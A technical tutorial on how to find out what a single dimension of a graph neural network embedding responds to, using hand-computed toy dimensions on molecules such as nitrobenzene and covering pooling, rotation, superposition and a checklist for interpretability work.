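# How to find out what a single dimension of a graph neural network embedding responds to

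## Graph neural networks, embeddings and their dimensions

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A molecule is a graph of atoms and bonds, and a social network is a graph of people and friendships. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine learning model that takes a graph as input and computes a list of numbers for each node, or one list for the whole graph. This list is called an embedding, and each position in it is a dimension. Chemists use GNN embeddings to predict properties such as solubility and toxicity, and internet companies use them to recommend friends and content.

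Training sets the numbers in an embedding, and nobody assigns a meaning to each dimension. A molecule's embedding may have 128 dimensions that together predict toxicity well, but finding out what the fiftieth one responds to requires studying the network. There is some evidence that this can work. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) trained a three-layer GNN on MUTAG, a small benchmark of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. They described one of its dimensions as a carbon ring detector and another as a detector of the nitro group, NO₂.

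### Message passing

Every node starts with a vector of features. For an atom this can be as simple as a one-hot code of its element, with a 1 in the position for carbon, nitrogen or oxygen and 0 elsewhere. Each layer of the network then updates every node's vector from its own current vector and those of its neighbours, a scheme known as message passing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer $k$ in two steps:

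$$a_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(k)}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, $h_v^{(0)}$ is its feature vector, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGGREGATE must give the same result for any order of the neighbours, because a graph doesn't order them. In the earlier version from *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017), each message can also depend on the edge, so a double bond can carry a different message from a single bond.

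The simplest useful layer adds up the neighbours. In the form that Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, give as the basic GNN, it is

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(h_v^{(k-1)} W_1 + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)} W_2\Big)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each dimension separately. One column of $W_1$ and the matching column of $W_2$ produce one dimension of the output.

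After one layer, a node's vector depends on the node and its direct neighbours, and after $L$ layers it depends on everything within $L$ steps. This region is the node's receptive field. *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Snapchat computes embeddings on graphs with tens of billions of edges by extracting, for each node, only the subgraph within $k$ steps that a $k$-layer network needs. An explanation of a node's value on one dimension can likewise be limited to the receptive field, because nothing outside it can have affected that value.

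Some newer designs do not limit a node's receptive field to nearby nodes. *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks* (2026) defines layers that include a term computed over all nodes of the graph. The main encoder in *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (Kulczykowski and Łabędzki, 2026) combines message passing in each layer with attention across the whole molecule, so the receptive field is the entire graph from the first layer on.

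The way a layer aggregates neighbours' features also limits what its dimensions can respond to. Xu and colleagues proved that a sum can preserve the full collection of neighbours' features, including repeats, while a mean preserves only their proportions and a maximum only which kinds are present. If all nodes have the same features, the mean is the same for two neighbours as for three, so no dimension of a mean-aggregating network can track a node's degree (its number of neighbours). Xu and colleagues gave every node the same feature in REDDIT-BINARY, a set of discussion threads to be sorted into two types. Their sum-based network classified 92.4% of the test graphs correctly and the mean-based one 50.0%, which is chance.

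### Two dimensions worked out by hand

A one-layer network on molecules is small enough to compute on paper. Hydrogen atoms are left out, as is common in chemical machine learning, which makes nitrobenzene (a benzene ring with a nitro group attached) a graph of nine atoms: six carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens. The network has two dimensions:

$$A(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big([v \text{ is N}] + \#\text{O neighbours of } v - 2\big)$$
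$$B(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big([v \text{ is C}] + \#\text{C neighbours of } v - 2\big)$$

Square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise, and ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Apart from the constant −2, this is the layer of Morris and colleagues, since adding up the neighbours' one-hot vectors counts the neighbours of each element. For A, the weights on the atom's own nitrogen feature and on its neighbours' oxygen feature are 1, and all other weights are 0.

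The nitrogen of nitrobenzene has two oxygen neighbours, so A is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 there, and it is 0 at the other eight atoms. Benzoic acid has the same ring with a carboxyl group in place of the nitro group. Its carboxyl carbon also has two oxygen neighbours but is not a nitrogen, so A is 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 there, and A detects the nitro group without error on these two molecules.

A also responds to groups other than nitro groups. In methyl nitrate, the nitrogen has three oxygen neighbours, one of which links it to the carbon, so A is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. This is twice the value for nitrobenzene, although chemists class methyl nitrate as a nitrate ester rather than a nitro compound. Dimethyl carbonate contains no nitrogen, but its central carbon has three oxygen neighbours, so A is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1, the same value as for a nitro group.

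B is 1 at a carbon with two carbon neighbours, whether or not that carbon is in a ring. Nitrobenzene alone suggests that B detects rings, because each of its six ring carbons has two carbon neighbours, which gives B = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, while B is 0 at the nitrogen and the oxygens. But B is also 1 at the middle carbon of propane, a chain of three carbons, because that carbon has two carbon neighbours too.

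Better training would only partly fix the second failure. Without ring or bond information in the input, a network of $L$ layers computes the same vector for a carbon in a plain carbon ring as for the middle carbon of a chain of $2L + 1$ carbons, because the chain's ends are too far away to affect the result. More layers help distinguish rings from short chains, but Morris and colleagues showed that networks of this kind, given identical starting features, assign the same vector to every node of a triangle and of a four-node cycle, however many layers they have. Kulczykowski and Łabędzki therefore add a positional code, based on random walks, to each atom's features. In a plain message-passing network, a label such as "ring detector" warrants some suspicion even before testing.

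A and B are deliberately crude versions of the two dimensions that Xuanyuan and colleagues found in their trained network. They are useful because we already know what each one responds to.

### From node values to graph values

So far A and B are node-level dimensions, with one value per atom. To get a single vector for the molecule, the network pools its node vectors, usually by taking the sum, mean or maximum of each dimension over all nodes. Each dimension of the pooled vector is a graph-level dimension. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) contrasts the node-level property "this node lies inside a triangle" with the graph-level property "this graph contains a triangle".

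For nitrobenzene, sum pooling gives A = 1 and B = 6, and mean pooling gives A = 1/9 and B = 6/9. The same calculation for the other molecules, with octane (a chain of eight carbons) added, gives:

| Molecule | Atoms | A, sum | A, mean | B, sum | B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrobenzene | 9 | 1 | 1/9 | 6 | 6/9 |
| Benzoic acid | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7/9 |
| Methyl nitrate | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
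| Dimethyl carbonate | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Propane | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Octane | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6/8 |

Pooling changes what a dimension responds to. Sum-pooled B has the same value for nitrobenzene and for octane, which has no ring, and under mean pooling octane scores higher. Mean-pooled A depends on the size of the molecule as well as its groups, so dimethyl carbonate, which has no nitrogen, scores higher than nitrobenzene because it has fewer atoms. Maximum pooling removes both the size effect and the count, so B is 1 for nitrobenzene, propane and octane. An explanation of a graph-level dimension therefore has to cover the pooling step as well as the underlying node-level dimension.

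Pooling keeps the dimensions separate, so dimension A of the graph embedding comes only from dimension A of the node embeddings. Many real networks then pass the pooled vector through another layer, as the encoder of Kulczykowski and Łabędzki does during pretraining. Each output dimension of that layer mixes all the pooled dimensions, so it no longer corresponds to a single dimension of the node embeddings.

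### Embeddings trained once and used many times

When a GNN is trained directly on labelled examples of a single task, its dimensions serve one prediction, and explaining that prediction may be enough. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations*, describe a two-stage approach often used in industry, which they attribute to scale, speed and the scarcity of labels. The first stage trains a GNN on a large amount of unlabelled data. The second stage freezes the GNN and trains small downstream models, sometimes hundreds, on its embeddings.

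Without labels, the training signal must come from the graphs themselves. *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning* (2026) uses two established methods. Deep Graph Infomax trains node vectors to agree with a summary of their own graph and to differ from those of a corrupted copy. GRACE makes two altered versions of a graph and trains the network to match each node with itself across the two. For molecules, Kulczykowski and Łabędzki cut fragments covering about 60% of the atoms and trained their encoder to place each fragment's embedding near that of the whole molecule. In *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (2026), Money-Kyrle, Dablander and colleagues trained a GNN to predict a molecule's fingerprint, a list of 2,048 bits that record which small substructures it contains,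 and used the frozen embeddings for 40 prediction tasks.

Social platforms do this on a much larger scale. Zhao and colleagues report that Snapchat feeds general-purpose user embeddings into both its retrieval and ranking systems. In *OmniSage*, Badrinath, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built one set of embeddings for five applications at Pinterest and measured a rise of about 2.5% in saved posts across the site.

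Such reuse makes the embedding worth explaining. The downstream tasks may not exist yet when the embedding is trained, so there is no prediction to explain, or there may be too many tasks to explain each one separately. Xie and colleagues give the example of ToxCast, a toxicity dataset with 167 prediction tasks, for which the standard explainers of 2022 would have had to be trained at least 167 times. They propose a single explainer for the embedding, which takes a condition vector as an extra input to indicate which dimensions matter.

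Misreading a dimension also does more harm when many models depend on it. Suppose a downstream model scores mutagenicity as three times sum-pooled A. Anyone who believes that A detects nitro groups will conclude that the model flags nitro compounds. It does give nitrobenzene a 3, but it also gives dimethyl carbonate a 3 and methyl nitrate a 6. The same person will misinterpret every other model that uses A, and inspecting the downstream weights will not reveal the mistake, even when those weights are completely transparent.

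Fingerprints are easier to interpret than embeddings because each bit stands for known substructures, though unrelated ones sometimes share a bit. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) compared 28 pretrained models on 25 datasets and found all but one to be worse than a standard fingerprint or practically equal to it. A chemist could therefore reasonably question whether embeddings are worth decoding.

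The best answer so far comes from combining the fingerprint with the embedding. On a benchmark of about 41,000 molecules tested against HIV, Kulczykowski and Łabędzki scored models by the chance that they rank a random active molecule above a random inactive one. A fingerprint alone scored 0.803, and adding a 32-number summary of the frozen embedding raised this to 0.830. Adding an untrained network of the same design did not improve the score. The pretrained embedding therefore holds useful information that the fingerprint lacks, but nobody has listed what that information is. According to Money-Kyrle and colleagues, researchers have rarely done more than check which molecules lie close together in the embedding.

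### Local and global explanations

Explaining what a dimension responds to can mean identifying the part of one graph that produced its value (a local explanation) or describing what it responds to across all graphs (a global explanation). The literature draws this distinction mostly for a network's predictions, using the terms instance-level and model-level, but it applies directly to a dimension because a dimension's value is also an output of the network.

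The local explanation for A is the nitrogen and its two oxygens in nitrobenzene, and the three oxygens around the central carbon in dimethyl carbonate. Both explanations are correct, but neither gives the rule for what A responds to. Someone who had studied only nitro compounds would see the same three atoms highlighted every time and would naturally conclude from these accurate local explanations that A responds to nitro groups.

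*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compares local and global explanations. Local explanations concern real inputs and are easier to understand, but experts have to look through many of them. Global explanations take less checking, but the patterns they produce may not match any graph that exists. The survey listed one global method for GNNs, which generated a graph that maximised the score of a class. Later global methods include the logical descriptions of Xuanyuan and colleagues and the plain-language rules of *GnnXemplar* (2025). Pertl and colleagues observed in 2025 that most work on GNNs still identifies which nodes or edges mattered, rather than what features the network has formed inside. They also warn that several features can share a dimension, which is called superposition, so there may be no single property for a global explanation to describe.

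The global explanation of A is that it is positive at any nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours and at any other atom with at least three, and grows by one with each further oxygen. The formula shows this because the inputs of a single layer are elements and counts. In a deeper network, the inputs to a dimension are other dimensions, which are also unlabelled.

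## Deciding whether a single dimension is worth explaining

Many training methods determine the distances and angles between embeddings but not the direction of the axes. A network trained this way could equally well have ended up with different numbers in every position, so what any one dimension responds to is an accident of that training run. Whether this applies to a given network depends mostly on a few design choices, which a researcher can look up before studying any responses.

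### Embeddings that can turn freely

Rotating an embedding means multiplying every vector $z$ by a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$. The dot product of any two embeddings stays the same:

$$(Rz)^\top (Rz') = z^\top R^\top R z' = z^\top z'$$

Lengths, distances and cosines can all be computed from dot products, so rotation leaves them unchanged too. If the training loss uses the embeddings only through these quantities, every rotated copy of the best embedding has the same loss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* and note that it applies to most losses in contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes GRACE.

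For GNNs, the graph auto-encoder that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, describe is a case that takes one line to check. It computes the node embeddings $Z$ and the predicted edges $\hat{E}$ as

$$Z = S\,\mathrm{ReLU}(S X W_0)\,W_1, \qquad \hat{E} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(Z Z^\top)$$

where $X$ holds the node features, $S$ is the matrix of edges scaled by node degrees, and $W_0$ and $W_1$ are learned weights. Replacing $W_1$ by $W_1 R$ turns $Z$ into $ZR$, and $ZR R^\top Z^\top = ZZ^\top$, so every predicted edge stays the same. On Cora, a network of citations between papers, the 16-dimensional embeddings ranked a hidden citation above a random non-citation 91% of the time. Any rotation of those 16 dimensions would score exactly the same. Kipf and Welling's variational version is less free, because it gives each node a separate variance for each dimension, which ties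 the model to its axes.

Later use of the embedding rarely changes this. A linear downstream model with weights $w$ gives the same output on rotated embeddings if its weights are rotated too, since $(Rw)^\top(Rz) = w^\top z$. Nearest-neighbour search uses only distances, which rotation preserves. A decision tree does depend on the axes, because it splits on one dimension at a time, but the embedding is already frozen when the tree is trained, so the tree doesn't influence what the dimensions respond to.

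### Turning A and B by 45 degrees

The two hand-made dimensions of the running example show how much a rotation can spoil. A 45-degree turn replaces them with

$$A' = \frac{A + B}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad B' = \frac{B - A}{\sqrt{2}}$$

At the nitrogen of nitrobenzene, where A = 1 and B = 0, A′ is 0.71. At each ring carbon, where A = 0 and B = 1, A′ is also 0.71. Anyone who looked for the atoms that A′ responds to would find the nitro nitrogen and the whole ring, all with equal strength. Sum pooling gives:

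| Molecule | A | B | A′ | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrobenzene | 1 | 6 | 4.95 | 3.54 |
| Benzoic acid | 0 | 7 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Methyl nitrate | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Dimethyl carbonate | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Propane | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Octane | 0 | 6 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

Nitrobenzene and benzoic acid now have the same value on A′, although only one of them has a nitro group. The rotation has not lost any information, since the dot product of their embeddings is still 42, and a downstream model that used to compute 3A gets the same result from 2.12A′ − 2.12B′. A chemist could write a correct description of A′ ("counts atoms with enough oxygen neighbours, plus carbons with enough carbon neighbours"), but that description would depend as much on the chosen angle as on the network.

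### What ties features to the axes

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a set of axes a privileged basis if something in the architecture makes them different from other directions. The usual cause is an activation function that acts on each dimension separately, such as ReLU. According to *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), this choice of function is why activations tend to line up with the axes.

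The example shows why ReLU has this effect. A and B are never negative, so a second ReLU wouldn't change them. After the rotation, the nitro nitrogen is at (0.71, −0.71), and a ReLU there would set B′ to 0. Rotating the result back gives A = 0.5 and B = 0.5, so the embedding now represents the nitrogen as half a ring carbon. A network that ends in a ReLU therefore can't produce the rotated embedding, because B′ is negative at the nitrogen.

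Wang and colleagues apply this remedy by adding a ReLU to the end of a contrastively trained image network, so that the vectors entering the loss contain no negative numbers. Two such vectors at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can then only swap places, because any other rotation makes some number negative. In their experiments, about 90% of the dimensions were zero for any one image, and the images that activated a dimension belonged to the same class more often than without the ReLU. The drawback was that in one example, 86 of 512 dimensions were zero for every image.

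Pooling can also tie features to the axes. Sum and mean pooling give the same result whether the rotation comes before or after them, but max pooling does not. Max-pooling A and B over nitrobenzene gives (1, 1), which the 45-degree rotation changes to (1.41, 0). Rotating each atom's (A, B) values first and then max-pooling gives (0.71, 0.71).

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested how much the axes matter in an image network trained to 92% accuracy. They randomly rotated a layer's values just before its activation function, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. Without activation functions, the next layer could undo the rotation, but in the real network it could not. When they repeated this layer after layer, accuracy fell about as much as if they had never trained those layers.

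It makes sense to ask what a single dimension responds to when a layer has a privileged basis, but Elhage and colleagues stress that features may still not line up with the axes. In Kipf and Welling's auto-encoder, the 32 hidden dimensions pass through a ReLU and the 16 embedding dimensions do not, so the hidden layer is a better place to start for someone who wants to interpret single dimensions.

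### Superposition and polysemantic dimensions

A dimension is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as A′ clearly does. Whether A is polysemantic depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. To a chemist who thinks in functional groups, it responds to nitro groups, nitrate esters and carbonates, but a single rule about oxygen neighbours covers all three.

Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In their toy model, five features had to fit into two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The features then interfered with each other, but two rarely occurred together, so the errors were rare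 enough that storing all five was better than dropping three.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example of superposition, storing two yes-or-no features in one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$ and reading them back as ReLU($h$) and ReLU(−$h$). This works unless both features are present, in which case $h = 0$ and both seem absent. The best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, so a linear probe that does badly is weak evidence that a feature is missing.

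Shi and colleagues define features as being in superposition when their directions are not all at right angles and one decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. By this definition, A′ and B′ are not in superposition, because the two features they mix still have directions at right angles. Rotating A′ and B′ back separates the features completely.

### Measuring overlap in graph neural networks

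Most of this work concerns image and language models. Pertl and colleagues ran the most direct study on GNNs, using two artificial datasets whose relevant features they already knew. They trained a graph convolutional network (GCN), which adds up neighbours after scaling them by degree; a graph isomorphism network (GIN), the sum-based design of Xu and colleagues; and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

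Every graph in PAIRWISE is a chain of 20 nodes, so the graphs differ only in their node features. Each node has one of 16 types with probability 0.9 and is blank otherwise. Label $c$ is on if two adjacent nodes both have type $c$.

CONJUNCTION does the reverse. A node's only feature is its degree, and the labels depend on cycles. The first label is on if the graph has both a triangle and a hexagon, and the second if it has both a square and a pentagon. The cycles share no nodes, and short paths connect them. A message-passing network can't recognise a cycle directly, but each cycle joins the rest of the graph at a single branching node, so the network can use the number of degree-2 nodes between branchings as a clue to the cycle's length.

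Pertl and colleagues define a feature as a direction in the embedding and find these directions in two ways. For graph labels, they use the class centroid, which is the average embedding of all held-out graphs that have only that label. For node properties such as "is of type 3", "is next to a node of type 3" or "lies in a triangle", they train a linear probe and use its weight vector. They keep a probe if it ranks a positive example above a negative one at least 60% of the time. Since chance is 50%, some of the directions they count may be poorly determined.

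Stacking the $k$ directions as rows gives a matrix $C$ with singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how far the rows spread along each independent direction. From these come the effective rank and the superposition index (SI):

$$\mathrm{EffRank}(C) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \quad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{SI} = \frac{k}{\mathrm{EffRank}(C)}$$

The effective rank estimates how many independent directions the features use, and SI is the number of features per direction. SI is 1 when each feature has its own direction.

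The second measure, Welch-normalised overlap (WNO), looks at angles. It takes the average squared cosine between pairs of features, written $\overline{\cos^2}$, and places it on a scale between the least possible overlap and the overlap of random directions. With $r$ as the effective rank rounded up, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{WNO} = \frac{\overline{\cos^2} - \mu^2}{1/r - \mu^2}, \qquad \mu^2 = \max\Big(0, \frac{k - r}{r(k-1)}\Big)$$

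Here $\mu^2$ is the Welch bound, the smallest average that $k$ directions in $r$ dimensions can have. A WNO of 0 means the best possible packing, 1 is what random directions give, and anything above 1 is worse than random.

Rotating an embedding changes neither SI nor WNO. The directions of A and B, (1, 0) and (0, 1), give SI = 1 and WNO = 0 both before and after a 45-degree rotation. An embedding can therefore score well on both measures even if its individual dimensions mix features. For comparison, two features with a cosine of 0.9 have an effective rank of 1.62, which gives SI = 1.24, and their WNO is 0.81/0.5 = 1.62.

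A third measure, the alignment index (AI), does depend on the axes. It scales each feature direction to length 1, takes the size of its largest coordinate, and averages over the features. With $u_{ij}$ as coordinate $j$ of the scaled direction of feature $i$, this is

$$\mathrm{AI} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_j |u_{ij}|$$

A and B score 1. After the 45-degree turn they score 0.71.

Random directions score about 0.53 on average in $d = 16$ dimensions, roughly twice the baseline of $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.25$ that Pertl and colleagues give. Their baseline is actually the lowest possible score, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and the largest coordinate is therefore at least $1/\sqrt{d}$. A direction scores this low only if all its coordinates are equally large. An index of 0.5 in 16 dimensions would be twice their baseline but show no alignment. The random average is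 about 0.61 at $d = 10$ and 0.48 at $d = 22$. Comparisons between networks of the same width are still valid.

### More width does not guarantee separate features

Features can still share dimensions when there are as many dimensions as classes. Pertl and colleagues varied the width of the last hidden layer on PAIRWISE, with 16 training runs per setting. As the layer widened, the overlap between features fell, rose again around the point where the number of dimensions matched the 16 classes, and then fell without rising again.

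They explain the bump by two effects of extra width, which gives existing features more room to spread out and lets the network form new ones. Near 16 dimensions, the new features take up the extra room. Once the network has learned all the features, further width goes into separating them. The peak usually came when the number of detectable features stopped growing, which fits this account.

In the widest networks, the class centroids were close to the best possible packing, while the node-level features often stayed near WNO = 1, no better than random. The layers after message passing can separate features that the node embeddings still mix, so a clean graph-level embedding is weak evidence that the node-level one is clean.

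CONJUNCTION gives a starker result. There are four cycle concepts and 16 dimensions, so each concept could have four dimensions to itself. Pertl and colleagues trained up to 250 networks per setting and counted those in which concept directions were nearly collinear, with an absolute cosine above 0.9:

| Network | Pooling | Node level, at least one pair | Node level, all pairs | Graph level, at least one pair |
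|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | mean | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN | max | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GIN | mean | 44.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GIN | max | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| GAT | mean | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT | max | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |

In most GCNs, at least two kinds of cycle had practically the same direction. In about one in seven GCNs with mean pooling, all four kinds did, so the network had something like a general direction for being in a cycle. Many of the networks with heavy overlap still classified every test graph correctly, so high accuracy doesn't show that the dimensions are easy to interpret.

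The pairs that merged were usually triangles with squares, or pentagons with hexagons. Pertl and colleagues trace this to message passing itself. Leaving out the activation functions, an $L$-layer network computes approximately

$$H \approx \sum_{m=0}^{L} S^m X \Theta_m$$

where each $\Theta_m$ is a matrix of learned weights and $S^m$ collects the walks of $m$ steps through the graph. A detector for triangles and a detector for squares have to draw on many of the same short walks, so their directions come out similar.

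Pertl and colleagues conclude from the table that max pooling reduces sharing at the node level. Almost all the evidence that it separates cycle concepts comes from the GCN, where sharing drops by nine points. The drops for GIN and GAT are three points and one point, which are within the sampling error of 250 runs, and sharing at the graph level went up in both.

### Sharper pooling and the axes

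The case that pooling aligns features with the axes is stronger on PAIRWISE, where Pertl and colleagues could vary it continuously. They used a power mean, which for non-negative values is

$$h_j = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{ij}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of node $i$ on dimension $j$ and $N$ is the number of nodes. At $p = 1$ this is the mean, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. For nitrobenzene, A goes from 0.11 at $p = 1$ to 0.58 at $p = 4$ and 1 at the maximum.

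The alignment index rose as $p$ went above 1, with both 10 and 22 dimensions. Sharper pooling over the whole graph mainly aligned the graph-level features. Using the power mean in the last message-passing layer instead also aligned node-level features, and fewer node-level features shared a direction. In the narrow networks, the index sometimes fell again above $p = 2$, where training became less stable.

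Their explanation starts from the gradient, which determines how much training changes each value. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, it is

$$\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_{ij}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} x_{mj}^{\,p}\Big)^{\frac{1}{p}-1} x_{ij}^{\,p-1}$$

Everything except the last factor is the same for all nodes. At $p = 1$ that factor is 1, so each node gets the same gradient and no direction stands out. At $p = 4$ it is the cube of the node's value, so a node with half the value of another gets an eighth of its gradient. Large coordinates grow faster than small ones, and the argument is that over many steps this concentrates features on single axes. But the formula compares nodes within one dimension, while alignment is about how one feature spreads across dimensions. The formula proves that sharper pooling makes the axes special, but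 the evidence that features align with them comes from the experiments.

A second argument is that noise does less damage to features aligned with a single axis. Under max pooling, a value from an irrelevant node replaces the true one whenever it is larger. A unit-length feature vector spread evenly over 16 dimensions has coordinates of 0.25, while one on a single axis has a coordinate of 1. The largest of 20 random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.15 is typically about 0.32, which is enough to replace the 0.25 but not the 1. Pertl and colleagues simulated this for 2 to 20 dimensions and found that axis-aligned vectors lost less information than randomly oriented ones.

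### Dead dimensions and rank collapse

A dimension is dead if a ReLU sets it to zero for every input. If the constant in A were −4 instead of −2, A would be 0 at every atom of all six molecules, so there would be nothing to explain.

Dead dimensions also affect the live ones, because the features have to share the dimensions that remain. Pertl and colleagues stacked the pooled embeddings of all graphs into a matrix and counted its singular values above one ten-thousandth of the largest. This count, the numerical rank, is the number of independent directions in use. In some PAIRWISE runs it stayed below the number of features the network had learned, sometimes far below, while accuracy remained high. Pertl and colleagues call this rank collapse. It is superposition in the strict sense of Elhage and colleagues, because there are more features than independent directions, even if the layer has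 enough dimensions for all the features. The overlap in CONJUNCTION is not necessarily superposition in that sense, because four directions can lie close together and still be independent.

Two mechanisms keep a network in this state. ReLU passes no gradient back through a dimension that is negative for every input, so the dimension tends to stay dead. The classification loss is also lower when class directions are more than 90 degrees apart, because evidence for one class then counts against the rest. Moving a class partly into an unused dimension weakens this effect. If two classes have a cosine of −0.5 and one of them shifts to have a component of 0.6 in a new dimension, the cosine becomes 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4, and the loss rises before the extra dimension can help reduce it.

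Collapse was more common in GIN, which applies a ReLU after aggregating, than in GCN. It was also more common in networks with narrow last layers. Replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU, which lets a small fraction of each negative value through, left far fewer dead dimensions. Pertl and colleagues recommend LeakyReLU, but it removes the strict non-negativity that keeps features aligned with the axes in the work of Wang and colleagues.

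### Polysemantic dimensions do not prove superposition

A dimension may respond to both rings and nitro groups because the network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. But polysemantic dimensions alone don't show that superposition is the cause, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. The cause could also be rotation, as A′ shows, or chance.

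Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, studied the part played by chance in a toy network with more than enough dimensions. Before training, random weights make some dimension the best match for each feature, and training then strengthens that match until the dimension represents the feature alone. If one dimension happens to be the best match for two unrelated features, it can end up representing both. With $n$ features and $m$ dimensions, the expected number of such coincidences is

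$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

With 16 features, the expected number of feature pairs that share a dimension by chance is 7.5 in 16 dimensions and still about 0.5 in 256. Preventing this sharing by widening the layer takes roughly as many dimensions as the square of the number of features, whereas superposition should become unnecessary once there are as many dimensions as features. The toy data contain only one feature at a time, so sharing a dimension does not hurt the toy network's performance. Rings and nitro groups often occur in the same molecule, which should make such sharing rarer in graph-level embeddings, though nobody seems to have measured it.

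The cause affects what to do next. A rotation can be undone, a chance coincidence will probably disappear in a second training run, and superposition calls for methods that look for more features than there are dimensions. The merged cycle concepts in CONJUNCTION seem to come from the message passing rather than any of these causes, because the networks mostly merged cycles of neighbouring lengths, whereas chance would merge all six pairs about equally often.

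### A checklist before starting

Five checks, in order of effort, show whether single dimensions are a sensible thing to explain. The first three need only the network's code.

1. **Final activation.** If the embedding comes straight out of a ReLU or another function that acts on each dimension separately, the axes are special. If it comes out of a linear layer, they may be arbitrary, and the last hidden layer with a ReLU is a better place to look.

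2. **Pooling.** Maximum pooling and power means favour the axes, while sums and means do not. A linear layer after pooling mixes the dimensions again, so it is safer to study the pooled vector before that layer.

3. **Training loss.** A loss that uses only dot products, cosines or distances does nothing to fix the axes. A penalty on the absolute values of the dimensions does, and so does a separate variance for each one. If neither the activation, the pooling nor the loss singles out the axes, explaining individual dimensions is probably a waste of time, and directions are the better target.

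4. **Dead dimensions.** Run the network on a few thousand varied graphs, drop every dimension that never changes, and compute the numerical rank of what remains. A rank well below the number of live dimensions means that many of them are near-copies or mixtures of others. A dimension that is dead on one dataset may still respond on another, so the graphs should resemble those the network will meet in use.

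5. **Stability over seeds.** Train the network again from a different random start, give both copies the same graphs, and pair each dimension with the one in the other copy that correlates with it best. Then rotate one embedding at random and repeat the matching. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports this comparison for image networks: dimensions matched clearly better on the original axes, and the match weakened steadily as the rotation grew. The match need not be close, however. Brown and colleagues found that separately trained image networks did not converge on the same set of dimensions, even when the networks were very wide. Some dimensions may therefore recur while others do not, and those that recur are the ones to explain first. A dimension without a counterpart can still have a true explanation, but it will hold only for that one trained network.

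## Measuring a dimension's response on real and constructed graphs

The most direct way to study a dimension is to run the network on many graphs and look at where its value is high, middling and zero. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained network over a few thousand graphs like those it will meet in use, and record the dimension's value at every node. If the dimension ends in a ReLU, record the value before the ReLU as well.
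2. Plot the distribution of the values.
3. Choose a threshold above which a node counts as responding.
4. Collect the receptive fields of nodes with the highest values, of nodes just above the threshold, and of nodes at zero. Take only one or two from each graph, or a single large graph may fill the list.
5. Write a description that fits all three groups, and check it on nodes that played no part in writing it.

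The six molecules of the running example have 40 atoms between them, with these values:

| Value | Atoms with this value on A | Atoms with this value on B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 0 | 37 | 21 |

A one-layer network gives the same value to any two atoms of the same element with the same neighbouring elements. The 40 atoms in the six molecules therefore fall into 13 kinds, and inspecting one of each is enough.

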